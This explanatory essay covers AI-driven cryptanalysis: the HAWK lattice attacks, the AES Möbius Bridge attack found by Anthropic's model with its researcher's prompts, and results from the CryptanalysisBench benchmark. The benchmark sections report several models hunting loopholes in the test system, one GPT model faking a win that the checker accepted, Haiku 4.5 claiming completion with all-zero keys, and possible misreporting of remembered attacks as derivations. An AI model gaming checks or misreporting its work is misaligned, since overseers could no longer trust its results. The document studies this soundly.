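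The other attack, and the source of that bibliography entry, is in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK* by Mureau and Pellet-Mary, two mathematicians at Bordeaux. The paper is dated 30 July 2026, two days after the announcement. It starts from a reduction that they published with Chevignard and others in 2025, and replaces HAWK's problem with one in three-quarters as many dimensions. They programmed the last part of the attack and tested it on versions smaller than HAWK-256. Their general method applies to a wider family of lattices than the other two attacks, which work only for HAWK's.

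The table compares the attacks by the dimension in which each has to solve the shortest vector problem. A lower dimension is better for the attacker. The designers' figures are practical estimates and the others are upper bounds, so the table probably understates the improvements.

| Attack | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack known to HAWK's designers | 211 | 452 | 940 |
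| Luo | 193 | 385 | 769 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 193 | 385 | 769 |
| Straznickas and Weis | 129 | 257 | 513 |

Under the Core-SVP model, the designers' estimate of the work needed to break HAWK-512 is 2¹³². The two weaker attacks, with a dimension of 385, reduce this to about 2¹¹², and Anthropic's attack reduces it to 2⁷⁵.

Leiden University's article says a human "reached similar results as the AI model later that week" but gives no name or reference. Mureau and Pellet-Mary are the most likely candidates, since the announcement came on a Tuesday and their paper appeared that Thursday. But they are two people, and their attack is much weaker than the model's, so "similar" would be an overstatement. Nobody appears to have confirmed the identification, and if the article refers to somebody else, that person's work is not publicly known.

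### How much time the model saved

When several people reach much the same result within weeks of each other, the result was probably within reach for all of them. Each may have done all the work and deserve credit for it, but without any one of them the discovery would have come only a little later. The same holds if one of them is a language model. Anthropic's model may have found the decisive idea by itself and still have made only a small counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the model.

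How well this argument fits HAWK depends on whether the other attacks were independent. Mureau and Pellet-Mary describe the attacks by Luo and by Anthropic as concurrent work. Their 28-page paper, with full proofs, appeared within two days of the announcement, so they had almost certainly started earlier. A note that Nelson and colleagues added to their abstract by 5 July at the latest provides some support for this. It thanks Pellet-Mary for her response to their paper, which uses the same 2025 reduction, so she was thinking about attacks of this kind weeks before Anthropic published. The announcement may have led Mureau and Pellet-Mary to release their paper sooner, since they added an overview of the method to the introduction only on 3 August.

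Luo's attack is weaker evidence of what people would have done without AI, because a model reportedly produced most of it. If the reports are right, less depended on Anthropic's model in particular, but language models in general were no less important, and arguably more so.

Anthropic contacted HAWK's designers in June, so its model had the attack at least 17 days before the date on Luo's draft and at least a month before Mureau and Pellet-Mary's paper. The attacks in the draft and the paper are weaker than the model's. No one is known to have matched the full result independently, and no one has been able to since 28 July, because everyone in the field has seen the answer.

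How long people would have taken to close the remaining gap is a matter of judgment. Mureau and Pellet-Mary find it striking that all three attacks end in lattices of nearly the same shape, and they suspect hidden similarities. Their lattice for HAWK-256 has 384 dimensions, the same number that Straznickas and Weis get when they use complex conjugation in their own construction. If the two lattices are closely related, Mureau and Pellet-Mary needed only a different symmetry to get the stronger attack. They or a reader of their paper might have made that change within weeks. But nobody had made it in the year after van Gent and Pulles posed the question, so it could also have taken a year or more.

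The difference may not have mattered much for HAWK itself. The two years planned for the third round would have given researchers time to improve on the weaker attacks before any decision to standardise the scheme. It is unclear whether those attacks alone would have persuaded the designers to withdraw, but they would at least have shown that the number system leaked more than the designers had allowed for. The Bordeaux paper would have been public within three months of HAWK entering the round.

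## The prompts behind the attack on seven-round AES

The AES attack matters less to cryptographers than the HAWK attack, but Anthropic published much more about how it came about. It quoted five messages that a researcher typed during the work and released an account of the run in which the central idea first appeared. Nasr and Carlini write in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that a language model discovered the improvements "completely autonomously", a claim that readers can compare with the messages.

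### A faster attack that nobody can run

The new attack improves on a meet-in-the-middle attack that Derbez, Fouque and Jean published in 2013. In the 2013 attack, the attacker computes forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the ciphertext, and looks for a match in an enormous table prepared in advance. The attacker must guess parts of the key to reach the middle of the cipher, and each byte guessed can multiply the work by up to 256.

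In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir removed one such guess near the start of the cipher. They looked up a fingerprint of the data instead of the data, and this fingerprint is the same whatever the value of the unknown byte. Claude Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that is unaffected by another unknown byte, near the end of the cipher, and called it the Möbius Bridge. The Möbius Bridge relies on the algebraic structure of the S-box, the substitution table that AES uses in every round.

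Nasr and Carlini show that computing the fingerprint in the obvious way takes so much work that the attack would be slightly slower than the one from 2013. The model also found several ways to compute it faster. Together they reduce the attack's work from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, which Anthropic rounds to a speed-up of 200 to 800 times.

The attack remains impractical. It covers seven of AES's ten rounds, and the attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ specially chosen blocks under a single key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an outside walkthrough of the result, estimates that just transmitting that much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. The 2013 attack needs the same amount of data.

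Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the main version of the attack is no improvement over the 2013 attack if attacks are rated by the largest of their time, data and memory requirements. They also give a version that balances the three, which lowers the largest requirement from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

### From "nothing easy to find" to an attack

A researcher at Anthropic built a harness in which Claude could propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, then asked for an attack that beat the best published ones. The first runs ended in refusals. In one, Claude wrote that it had found nothing on five, six or seven rounds "because there's nothing easy to find". In another, it suggested that "the target has to change". This was defensible, since specialists had studied AES for over two decades and the best published seven-round attack still dated from 2013.

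The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and that they "need a good amount of prompting". In response, the model rewrote its own harness to include instructions to search for novel ideas. It then found some new ideas for attacking six rounds. The researcher next asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?" ("r7" means seven rounds), and reminded the model that the point was to beat existing approaches.

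A few hours later the model was still trying simple attacks, and the researcher told it the goal was to find new ones. The next morning the model proposed moving to a different cipher. The researcher refused and asked for something worth publishing. In the last message Anthropic quotes, sent that night, the researcher said they were not looking for low-hanging fruit and wanted "proper research".

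The model came up with the Möbius Bridge "three days later". Anthropic doesn't make clear whether this means three days after the suggestion of seven rounds or after the last message, but either way the model worked for more than a day after the last message before it had the idea. It then spent a few more days refining the attack. By the end it had produced a billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in, at a cost of about $100,000.

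Anthropic says it gave the model "just three substantive prompts", but it quotes five messages. It counts only the three sent after the suggestion to attack seven rounds. This leaves out the suggestion itself, which set the target of the finished attack, and an earlier message about models giving up, which led to a new harness. Those two messages had the most visible effects of the five.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* repeats the count of three and leaves out the suggestion of seven rounds. It also reports that the researcher encouraged the model to look for "genuinely novel ideas". In Anthropic's account, that instruction was in the harness the model had rewritten, so the article credits the researcher with something the model did.

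There may also have been more than five messages, since the word "substantive" suggests that Anthropic left out others it considered too minor to count. Anthropic also replaced some words in the message about changing targets with dots. The missing words are probably harmless, but readers can't check whether they included technical guidance.

### What kind of help the messages gave

The table classifies the five messages as framing or nontechnical steering.

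| Message, in paraphrase | When the researcher sent it | Kind of input | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models give up too early and need prompting | After the first runs had failed | Nontechnical steering | The model rewrote its harness and found ideas for six rounds |
| Try seven rounds and beat existing approaches | After the six-round ideas | Framing | The model searched for several days |
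| Work like a top researcher and find new attacks | A few hours later | Nontechnical steering | Anthropic reports no specific effect |
| Keep the target and find something worth publishing | The next morning | Framing, with some steering | The model stayed with AES |
| Look for hard findings and skip the easy ones | That night | Nontechnical steering | The model found the Möbius Bridge some days later |

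Nothing in these messages would help a cryptanalyst who was stuck. They don't mention the S-box, recommend a paper or a method, or correct a mistake. Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering that the whole exchange was "kind of hilarious" and concluded that the team had simply kept the model working until it found something.

The suggestion of seven rounds comes closest to technical guidance. An expert might have chosen seven because the best published attack on six rounds already takes far less work than the seven-round one, which leaves less room for improvement. But seven is also the obvious number to try after six, and the researcher was sending the model back to a target it had already tried and abandoned. The failure report from the model's first runs shows that they covered seven rounds.

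The messages are only part of the human input, because someone also had to give the harness instructions and papers. Anthropic's post does not reproduce the instructions, but readers can infer some of them from the account of the discovery.

### The run that found the idea

Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) covers a single run by one agent. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem. This one begins with the agent's brief, which concerned six-round AES rather than seven-round. The agent was to act as an "inventor" and come up with a new family of attacks, as original as differential cryptanalysis had been in 1990. The brief ruled out five known families, including meet-in-the-middle attacks, and suggested nine directions to explore.

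The agent also inherited the work of other agents, which had already tested about 200 variants of known attacks on six rounds. Their files included a table of the best published results, seven proved facts about AES, and the notes of four earlier "inventors". A "critic" had reviewed the latest batch of twelve agents and found that none had improved on any published attack. The review is dated 9 April 2026. If that date is correct, the discovery came more than three months before the announcement.

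After reading all this, the agent considered many ideas and rejected most of them as old methods in another form. It kept returning to the fact that the main step in the S-box, which cryptanalysts usually treat as the obstacle, is a Möbius transformation. This type of map leaves a certain ratio between any four values unchanged, and so does adding a key.

The ratio was predictable for only two rounds, but the brief had asked for structure at four or more. The agent recorded "no attack claimed" and finished after 35 turns and about 19 minutes. In its suggestions for later agents, it wrote that the ratio does not depend on the last round's key and might be worth combining with another method. Later agents used its report to build the seven-round attack, which belongs to one of the families that the brief had ruled out.

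Other agents had already explored many dead ends, so it would be misleading to say that the model found the idea in 19 minutes. That run produced only the start of the attack. Anthropic has not released the later runs, so outsiders can't see how a remark about ratios became a way to avoid guessing a key byte, or how the model made that method fast enough to be useful.

Anthropic also does not say who wrote the brief. One of its nine directions was to study how groups of transformations act on the cipher's internal state, and Möbius transformations form such a group. If the researcher wrote that list, it was technical guidance, though very general, but if the model wrote it while rewriting the harness, it was part of the model's own work. The model is more likely to have written it, because the brief's demand for novelty matches what Anthropic says the model added, and because someone who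 was not a cryptographer would have struggled to write it.

### What a chain of thought can prove

The released text is Mythos Preview's own later description of what it did, not a log. The model rewrote the original for clarity. Anthropic says that the new version keeps every action in order but summarises the programs and their output, and that no person edited anything except the abstract.

It is still useful evidence, because a specialist can check the mathematics and see how the agent got from textbook facts to the ratio, including the candidates it dropped. This makes it less likely that the model recalled a finished attack from its training data. The run was also short, which left little opportunity for anyone to step in.

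The details of the agent's account need more caution, because its statements about its own work are not always accurate. It headed the last entry in its notebook "Hour 6", although the session had lasted 19 minutes. It also noticed that it had overstated a claim in its report and considered correcting it, but left it because the passage was speculative. Neither slip affects the main idea. Researchers also can't assume that the reasons a model writes down are the ones that produced its choices.

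No account of one run can show that people stayed out of the others. Only a complete log of the project could do that.

### Elicitation or direction?

One plausible reading of the five messages is that they contained no cryptographic idea, so the discovery was the model's. Another plausible reading is that the model would have stopped or changed targets without them, so human direction was necessary.

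The evidence for the first reading is good, with reservations about the brief and the missing words. It is strongest for the later part of the work, when the model developed faster methods of computing the fingerprint. The attack would have gained nothing without these methods, and Anthropic quotes no human message from the days when the model developed them. Nasr and Carlini credit the model with the methods, the arguments for their correctness, and the bridge.

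The second reading is also well supported, at least for some of the messages. Before the first message, runs were ending with the conclusion that there was nothing to find, and before the fourth, the model had proposed leaving AES altogether. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* stresses that the model did not decide for itself to study AES, and describes the model as a tool that the two researchers used. There is no such evidence for the third and fifth messages, and the model might have found the bridge without them.

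Both readings can be true, because the first is about where the idea came from and the second is about what had to happen for anyone to have it. AI researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to use an ability it already has. A message telling a model to "try harder" can't teach it anything about AES, so if the model then succeeds, it must already have had the ability, however unlikely it was to use it unprompted.

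Direction requires more of a person, who has to follow the work and judge what it needs next. The researcher did some of this. They noticed that the model was looking for easy attacks and later that it was proposing to switch ciphers, and each time they told it to stop. It is unclear from the messages whether this took any judgment, because a short program could send the same reply whenever a run ended without a result or the model proposed a new target.

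An experiment could settle that. Anthropic would start many runs with the same model, harness and papers, and divide them into three groups. The first would get no messages after the start. In the second, a program would send a fixed message, such as "keep to this target and look for something new", every time an agent stopped or tried to change the task. In the third, a person would read the output and respond as the researcher did.

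If the second group found the attack about as often as the third, a person's judgment would have added little, and the harness could be set to give the same "direction". If only the third group found it, the timing or content of the researcher's replies must have mattered, even though they contained no cryptography. If the first group did as well as the others, the encouragement was unnecessary and the early refusals were bad luck.

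At $100,000 a run, ten runs in each group would cost $3 million. Anthropic could save money by stopping each run once the bridge appeared. The experiment should also include ciphers with no known better attack, because otherwise it would benefit from hindsight. The researcher who told the model not to give up didn't know there was anything to find. On a cipher with no weakness, the same advice would have used up the budget or produced a false claim. Deciding how long to continue was also a human contribution, and a program can make that decision only if someone sets the limit in advance.

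Anthropic's post reports no such comparison. The evidence so far best supports the conclusion that the model had the cryptographic idea and a person kept it from abandoning the search, but this doesn't settle how much credit each deserves.

### Hundreds of hours of checking

Nasr and Carlini took nearly a month to check the attack, compared with a week for the model. They spent several hundred hours on it, according to Anthropic, including time to learn enough cryptography to follow the argument and to prepare the paper. Both have long records in security research, but neither is a cryptographer, and specialists in AES would probably have been quicker.

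Nasr and Carlini compare the "tens of hours" in which the model found the core idea with the hundreds they spent on validation. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since many agents can work at once and the human hours include writing, but validation clearly took more of people's time than finding the idea did. They write that a paradigm in which people mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable".

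They could not run the attack, so they tested its parts. They ran the whole procedure on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered every key they tried. On full-size seven-round AES they recovered all 50 keys they tried, but they had to take two shortcuts that relied on already knowing the key. They supplied the one table entry that should match, and they picked out a rare pair of plaintexts that a real attacker would have to search for. The search for the pair is unchanged from the 2013 attack, so skipping it adds little risk.

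Skipping the table is more serious, because a real table would hold a vast number of wrong entries, any of which might match by chance. To estimate how often that would happen, they took one key and tried all 4.3 billion values of four of its bytes. Only the correct value matched. They also used three billion samples to measure how often fingerprints of random data match.

The researchers designed these experiments, but a language model carried them out. The model's work was therefore partly checked by a model, which is a weakness if both are prone to the same mistakes. Others can repeat the experiments, though, because the released code covers each one in the paper, according to The Hacker News. Six cryptographers also commented on an early draft, including Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, who published the 2010 attack, and Derbez and Jean, who published the 2013 attack with a third researcher.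 Nasr and Carlini thank them but don't report what they said, so their comments should not be taken as an endorsement.

### Is the speed-up real?

Green calls the AES result a modest improvement and doubts how "real" the speed-up is, because nobody can run an attack of this size. The attack exists only as an analysis on paper, and it may or may not save time once someone has worked out all the details.

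Measurements in the paper's appendix partly answer him. Nasr and Carlini programmed the two operations that the full attack would repeat most often, timed them on a real processor, and did the same for the 2013 attack. Scaled up to the full attacks, the timings imply that the new attack is about 360 times faster than the old one as published, compared with an estimate of about 840 times from counting operations. Part of the gain comes from programming improvements that would also speed up the old attack. With those improvements applied to both, the new attack is about 115 times faster.

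On the miniature cipher, they could time both attacks from start to finish. The new attack needed 64 times fewer table lookups but recovered a key only 18 to 20 times faster, because each lookup takes more preparation. Its table also takes longer to build. When that time is spread over the 50 keys in the test, the new attack is only 10 or 11 times faster.

Every test showed a speed-up, though a smaller one than expected from the count of operations. Green's doubt still applies to the headline figure, because the full-size comparison multiplies timings of small pieces by astronomically large numbers, and nobody can time a search of a table that no computer could hold. Based on the measurements, the speed-up is probably about a hundredfold, or several hundredfold against the published version. Since the data requirement rules out any real use, the exact factor matters mainly to people who study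 AES.

### Verification as the bottleneck

Green thinks models are good at producing real results but even better at producing misleading ones that look real. He has been putting his own research questions to advanced models, including an unreleased one, and has received some surprising "results" that he then had to sort out. In his experience, this often makes human attention more necessary than before. He expects the need for checking to slow progress in cryptanalysis for some time, except where an attack is devastating.

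Anthropic largely agrees. It reports that its researchers had spent most of their time over the previous few months on verification and were reaching the limits of their own knowledge. It compares this to software security, where models already find bugs faster than people can confirm and fix them.

Both suggest machine-checked proof as the remedy. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have produced their paper ten times faster if a computer had been able to check the attack without running it. Green warns that such a proof is only as good as the statement it proves, and that experts often have to check the statement. In the AES paper, for example, the machine-checked theorem bounds accidental matches between complete fingerprints of random data, but the attack stores shortened fingerprints, so the theorem does not cover the case that matters most.

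An attack needs far less checking if researchers can run it. Anthropic mentions that Mythos Preview later found an attack on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts and 2⁸⁶ steps, so nobody could run it. The new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts, about a billion, and takes less than an hour on a modern desktop computer, so researchers can test it on a random key.

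Anthropic was accordingly much more confident in this attack than in the one on AES, though it understood this one less well. Researchers can confirm that an attack works by running it, even if they don't yet know why it works. When Anthropic announced the result, it had yet to work out exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover than others, and how far the method extends to 14 rounds. The attack does not affect the full 24-round cipher.

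The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another cipher. It improved attacks on three other designs, including SHA-1, by less than a factor of ten each. A gain that small in an attack too large to run would be even harder to confirm than the gain on AES.

For the LEA attack, Anthropic published no prompts and no chain of thought, so outsiders can't judge how much people contributed to it.

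## What models do alone on a cryptanalysis benchmark

Only Anthropic has given a first-hand account of what people did in its two attacks. A benchmark avoids this problem because its builders decide the human input in advance and keep it the same for every model. CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues published in July 2026, tests models this way on schemes that cryptographers had proposed for real use.

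Earlier benchmarks used easier problems. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) gave models encrypted texts to decrypt, and *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,358 decryption problems. Several benchmarks used toy ciphers like Vigenère, which people learned to break in the 19th century. Others borrowed puzzles from hacking contests, where the organisers plant a weakness in each puzzle. The weaknesses in CryptanalysisBench's schemes were not planted, and most of the schemes had no published practical attack.

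### 191 tasks under fixed rules

Four NIST competitions supplied 183 of the schemes: 15 ciphers from the AES competition, 50 hash functions, 55 encryption schemes for small devices, and 63 post-quantum schemes. The other eight are the signature scheme AIMer, a 1987 cipher called FEAL-4 that textbooks use as an exercise, and six other ciphers.

Tier 1 contains the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, most of which are weak designs. NIST eliminated every competition entry among them except SIKE in the first or second round. Tier 2 contains the remaining 142 schemes, which have no known attacks or only attacks too slow to be practical. Models try to break the Tier 2 schemes at full strength and in three weakened versions, labelled easy, medium and hard.

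The benchmark also has a challenge set of seven well-studied ciphers, including AES. Each cipher uses the largest number of rounds for which someone has published an attack that is infeasible to run. For AES that is seven rounds, the same version that Anthropic's attack targets.

Every task comes with the scheme's source code and one or more security games. A security game is a formal contest between an attacker and a program that holds the secrets. Its rules set what the attacker may ask the program and what counts as winning, such as recovering a key, forging a message, or telling which of two messages the program encrypted. Random guessing would win that last game half the time, so the checker runs it 20 times and requires 17 wins, which a guesser would reach about once in 800 attempts.

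In the main experiment, each agent had two hours on eight processor cores to develop an attack script. The script then had up to two more hours to win against fresh secrets, and a win in either of the two runs counted.

### What people had settled in advance

People chose the schemes, wrote the rules and decided what would count as success. The agent had to find the weakness, turn it into an attack and write code that would run unattended. Where a task offered several games, the agent could also choose between them, which mattered because some were much easier to win than others. It was allowed to use the internet to install software but not to look up the scheme, so the only literature it could use was what it remembered. An audit of the logs found no searches for the schemes.

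All tasks used the same written instructions, apart from details like time limits, so the instructions could not contain a hint about any particular scheme. This is better evidence that nobody gave technical guidance than Anthropic has published for either of its attacks. The source code did occasionally contain hints. For one scheme, RLCE-KEM, it included the designers' analysis tool, with a message naming a type of attack that can break the scheme. GLM-5.2, one of the models tested, received this message but ignored it.

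The instructions contained a lot of nontechnical steering. Fluri and colleagues told the models that cryptanalysis was legitimate research, compared refusing to take part to a chemistry student refusing to titrate an acid, and told the models to keep going if they had not yet won. In the AES work, a researcher typed similar encouragement after the first runs had given up. Putting the encouragement in the instructions makes conditions equal for all models, but the results then can't show whether a model would persist without it.

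One sentence in the instructions assured the models that the algorithm could be broken in a reasonable amount of time. This was true for Tier 1, and it gave models a reason to keep looking when they would otherwise have concluded that a scheme was secure. Researchers attacking a new scheme don't have that assurance, so the Tier 1 scores may overstate how well the models would do on such a scheme. For most of Tier 2, nobody knew whether the sentence was true.

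### Many old breaks and few new ones

The percentages in the table are the share of weakened versions that each of the five models broke. The last column leaves out the seven ciphers in the challenge set.

| Model | Tier 1 (of 49) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Tier 2 at full strength (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 8 |
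| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 12 |

All five models broke 24 of the Tier 1 schemes. But about 22% of each model's successful attacks in this tier exploited a bug in the reference code (the sample program that designers publish with a scheme) and would have failed against a correct program. Excluding those attacks, Mythos 5 broke 33 of the 49 designs and GLM-5.2 broke 25.

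Older models did far worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 schemes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, while the next Sonnet version broke 34. Anthropic writes that within one year language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The benchmark is stronger evidence for the early failures than for the discovery of new flaws, because most of the improvement was on schemes that people had already broken.

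On the weakened versions, the models mostly applied textbook methods. Those attacks depend on the weakening and are not expected to work on the full schemes. The models found fewer genuine attacks as the versions got harder. Mythos 5 found 38 at the easy level and about eight at the hard level, while the other models each found between 13 and 21 at the easy level and about one at the hard level.

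### Two design flaws among 14 full-strength breaks

Together, the models broke 14 different Tier 2 schemes at full strength. A successful script shows that an attack works but not what kind of fault it exploits, so Fluri and colleagues examined the traces, which record what each agent wrote and did. In ten cases, the fault was in reference code that contradicted a clear specification. In two more, LIMA and DAGS, the specification omitted something that security depends on, so a programmer could follow it exactly and still produce an insecure program. Only SpoC and KINDI had a flaw in the design itself.

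SpoC is an encryption scheme for small devices that also detects tampering. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately found the same key-recovery attack on the complete scheme. Earlier published attacks worked only on reduced versions or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant. Fluri and colleagues take the two models' agreement as a sign that the attack exploits a flaw in the design and was not a lucky find. The agreement is weaker evidence that the models reasoned independently, because both come from Anthropic and may have learned from much of the same material. But as far as anyone knows, this attack had not been published, so the models could not have remembered it.

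The error that Mythos 5 exposed in KINDI's security proof mattered because the designers had relied on the proof to justify leaving out a standard safeguard to save computing time. Mistakes of this kind may be common. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) describes asking language models to check the security proofs in papers from Eurocrypt 2026. The models found problems in most of the proofs, though a faulty proof does not mean the result is false.

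NIST had chosen neither SpoC nor KINDI as a standard, so the discoveries put no standard at risk. Some Tier 2 schemes received little attention after NIST eliminated them, so a new flaw in one of them may have gone unnoticed only because few people had looked. A model that examines all 142 is still doing work that specialists had little reason to do.

More design flaws followed in November. *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model* (2026) describes how the AI company MiniMax ran an unreleased model on Tier 2 with the same setup. The model found practical attacks on the full designs of Waterfall, Blender and LOCKER. The five earlier models had broken Blender and LOCKER only through faulty code, and Waterfall only in weakened form. If these three are counted the same way as SpoC and KINDI, the number of full-strength schemes with design-level breaks rose from two to five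 in four months.

All three new attacks finish within seconds, so they are easy to test. MiniMax's model also found more than a dozen unreported bugs in reference code. One of them, a typing error in the official program for the signature scheme DRS, let an attacker forge signatures.

Sorting such findings still takes judgment. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a project outside the benchmark in which agents proposed and tested attacks without help, and a researcher then decided whether the evidence showed a break, a lesser defect or only a gap in what the designers had covered. Naskrecki reports that eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims, and that the project found no attack on three other targets.

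### Recall or rediscovery?

Every Tier 1 scheme has a publicly documented attack, which may have been in a model's training data. Fluri and colleagues looked for signs of this in the traces. The Claude models often named a known attack soon after seeing the code, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely did. On FEAL-4, for example, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 immediately recognised the cipher and the standard way to break it. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 mentioned no earlier work and used a general-purpose equation solver.

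Sonnet 5 also remembered the standard attack on FEAL-4 but chose the solver instead, so a model that names an attack has not necessarily relied on it. A model that doesn't mention a known attack may not have worked out its own either, because the instructions told the models not to recall solutions. Mythos 5 wrote of one scheme, TRIAD, "it was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have led models to present remembered attacks as their own derivations.

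In a separate experiment, the researchers put a description of the published attack in the task folder. Opus 4.8 went from 36 schemes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. Opus 4.8 gained most because it had often aimed for a harder goal than the task required, and it found an easier one in the description. On the scheme pqsigRM, Sonnet 5 had forged a signature in seconds without the description, but with it, the model attempted the much slower published attack and did not finish.

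This experiment can't separate recall from rediscovery, since a model would gain little from the paper whether it remembered the attack or could derive it. The experiment is more useful for measuring how much technical guidance helps. A paper containing the whole attack is about as much guidance as anyone could give, yet Mythos 5 broke only two more schemes with it, a difference that could be chance. However, on close to half of the tasks that models solved with the paper available, the agent never opened it. In one case, Sonnet 5 took the paper for a leaked solution and avoided it.

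### AIMer, an attack too recent to remember

AIMer, which won a Korean competition for post-quantum signatures, is a cleaner test. Biryukov, García Fernández and Udovenko published an efficient attack on its core function in May 2026, after the reported training data of every model tested had ended in January 2026 or earlier.

The attack applies when someone misuses the function by combining one secret with many different public values. Each value gives the attacker more information, so the task is harder with fewer values. The paper gives a simple method that needs about 109 values and a more sophisticated one, its main contribution, that can work with as few as 11. Fluri and colleagues tested six models, the original five and Claude Opus 4.7, at five levels of difficulty.

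GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 recovered the secret when they could use as many values as they liked. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did so with 150 values and with 25. No model succeeded with 15 or 11. No model reproduced the paper's main method at any level, even where it would have been the most efficient choice. Several moved towards it but got stuck on the difficulty the method was invented to overcome.

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 missed the paper's deepest idea, but they improved on its simple method with a shortcut that had not been published. The shortcut reduced the number of values required to about 24, less than a quarter of what the simple method needs.

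The results were also erratic. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded with 25 values but failed with an unlimited supply, although they could have ignored the extra ones. A single success or failure is therefore a poor measure of what a model can do. Fluri and colleagues call the AIMer evidence suggestive, which is a fair description of evidence from one scheme. The models may have done worse on AIMer because memory helped them elsewhere in Tier 1, or because AIMer is harder than most of the other schemes.

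### Right diagnosis, no working attack

In Tier 1, models that had found the right weakness often tried to recover the full key when a forgery would have been enough, or used a general-purpose solver that did not finish in time. Weaker models failed earlier. Haiku 4.5, for example, often treated the scheme as a black box, submitted an answer such as an all-zero key, and reported the task as complete.

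To see how much the time limit mattered, Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. Its Tier 1 score rose from 42 to 47. It broke SIKE, which no model had broken in two hours, in 8.9 hours using the published attack. In Tier 2, counting every version separately, it gained 57 wins and lost 12 earlier ones. In about 49 of the 57, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run and had only lacked time to finish the attack.

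More time helped less with the full-strength Tier 2 schemes. Mythos 5 broke nine more of them, mostly by exploiting faulty code. Fluri and colleagues suggest that modest human help in finishing attacks, practical rather than mathematical, could raise the scores much further, since some failed runs had already produced a valid collision or recovered a key. They did not test this, but it fits the rest of their evidence.

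When they concluded that a full-strength scheme was secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test system. GPT-5.5 did this most aggressively, running hundreds of automated sessions at a time. The assurance that an attack existed may have encouraged the search for loopholes, because a model that believed it and found no flaw in the scheme had reason to look elsewhere. The exception was Opus 4.8, which built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack and reported that it had failed.

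In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took control of the program that ran the game and faked a win, which the checker accepted. With automatic checking, a person doesn't have to judge each attack, but someone still has to confirm that the model attacked the scheme and not the checker.

### Who built the test and what it leaves out

Three of the eight people who wrote the benchmark paper work at Anthropic, and two of them, Nasr and Carlini, also wrote the paper on the AES attack. Anthropic also made the highest-scoring model, and the team had access to it through these colleagues. The scoring leaves little room for favouritism, because a script either wins the game or does not, and other researchers can run the benchmark themselves. The team had more discretion in choosing the schemes and in sorting wins into design flaws and code bugs.

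The comparison between companies is less reliable. Fluri and colleagues could not test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the work. GPT-5.5's score is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI's strongest model of the time compared with Mythos 5. Safeguards can also distort a test without stopping it. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, which answered instead. An evaluator who did not search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

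For most schemes, the researchers asked Opus 4.8, one of the models under test, to propose settings for the weakened versions, and this process sometimes introduced accidental faults. One weakened hash function, for example, ignored the end of the message, which made collisions trivial to find. Eight or nine of each model's wins came from such faults. Fluri and colleagues separated these wins from genuine attacks in their analysis, but the percentages in the table include them.

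The benchmark also records only attacks that can run within its limits, so neither of Anthropic's two main results would have counted. Nobody can run the AES attack, and the attack on HAWK-256 takes about 355 core-hours, while a benchmark script gets 16. Low scores on strong schemes therefore don't show that a model can't make important discoveries about them.

A failed attempt may also mean that there was no attack to find. Aumasson expects established ciphers and hash functions to withstand language models, because their designers removed the mathematical structure attackers could exploit and specialists have spent thousands of hours testing what remains. He helped design BLAKE, one of the hash functions in the benchmark, so he is not a neutral judge. If he is right, even a much better model would leave many of the Tier 2 schemes unbroken.

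## How much steering researchers report in daily use

Researchers can step in when a model goes wrong, which nobody can do in a benchmark. Markku-Juhani Saarinen did so constantly, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours to program and test one claimed attack on HAWK. If the total was 300, he averaged about one every ten minutes, day and night. Anthropic quotes five messages for its whole attack on AES.

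### Two days on the "Guessing Game"

Nelson and colleagues claimed an attack that they believed would recover a HAWK key in polynomial time, but they had not programmed it. In his talk, Saarinen says one would like to ask a model, for example, to read the paper, check it and write a prototype. In reality, he says, you can't reliably do anything very advanced in one go, so you have to direct the work yourself and keep asking for code and tests.

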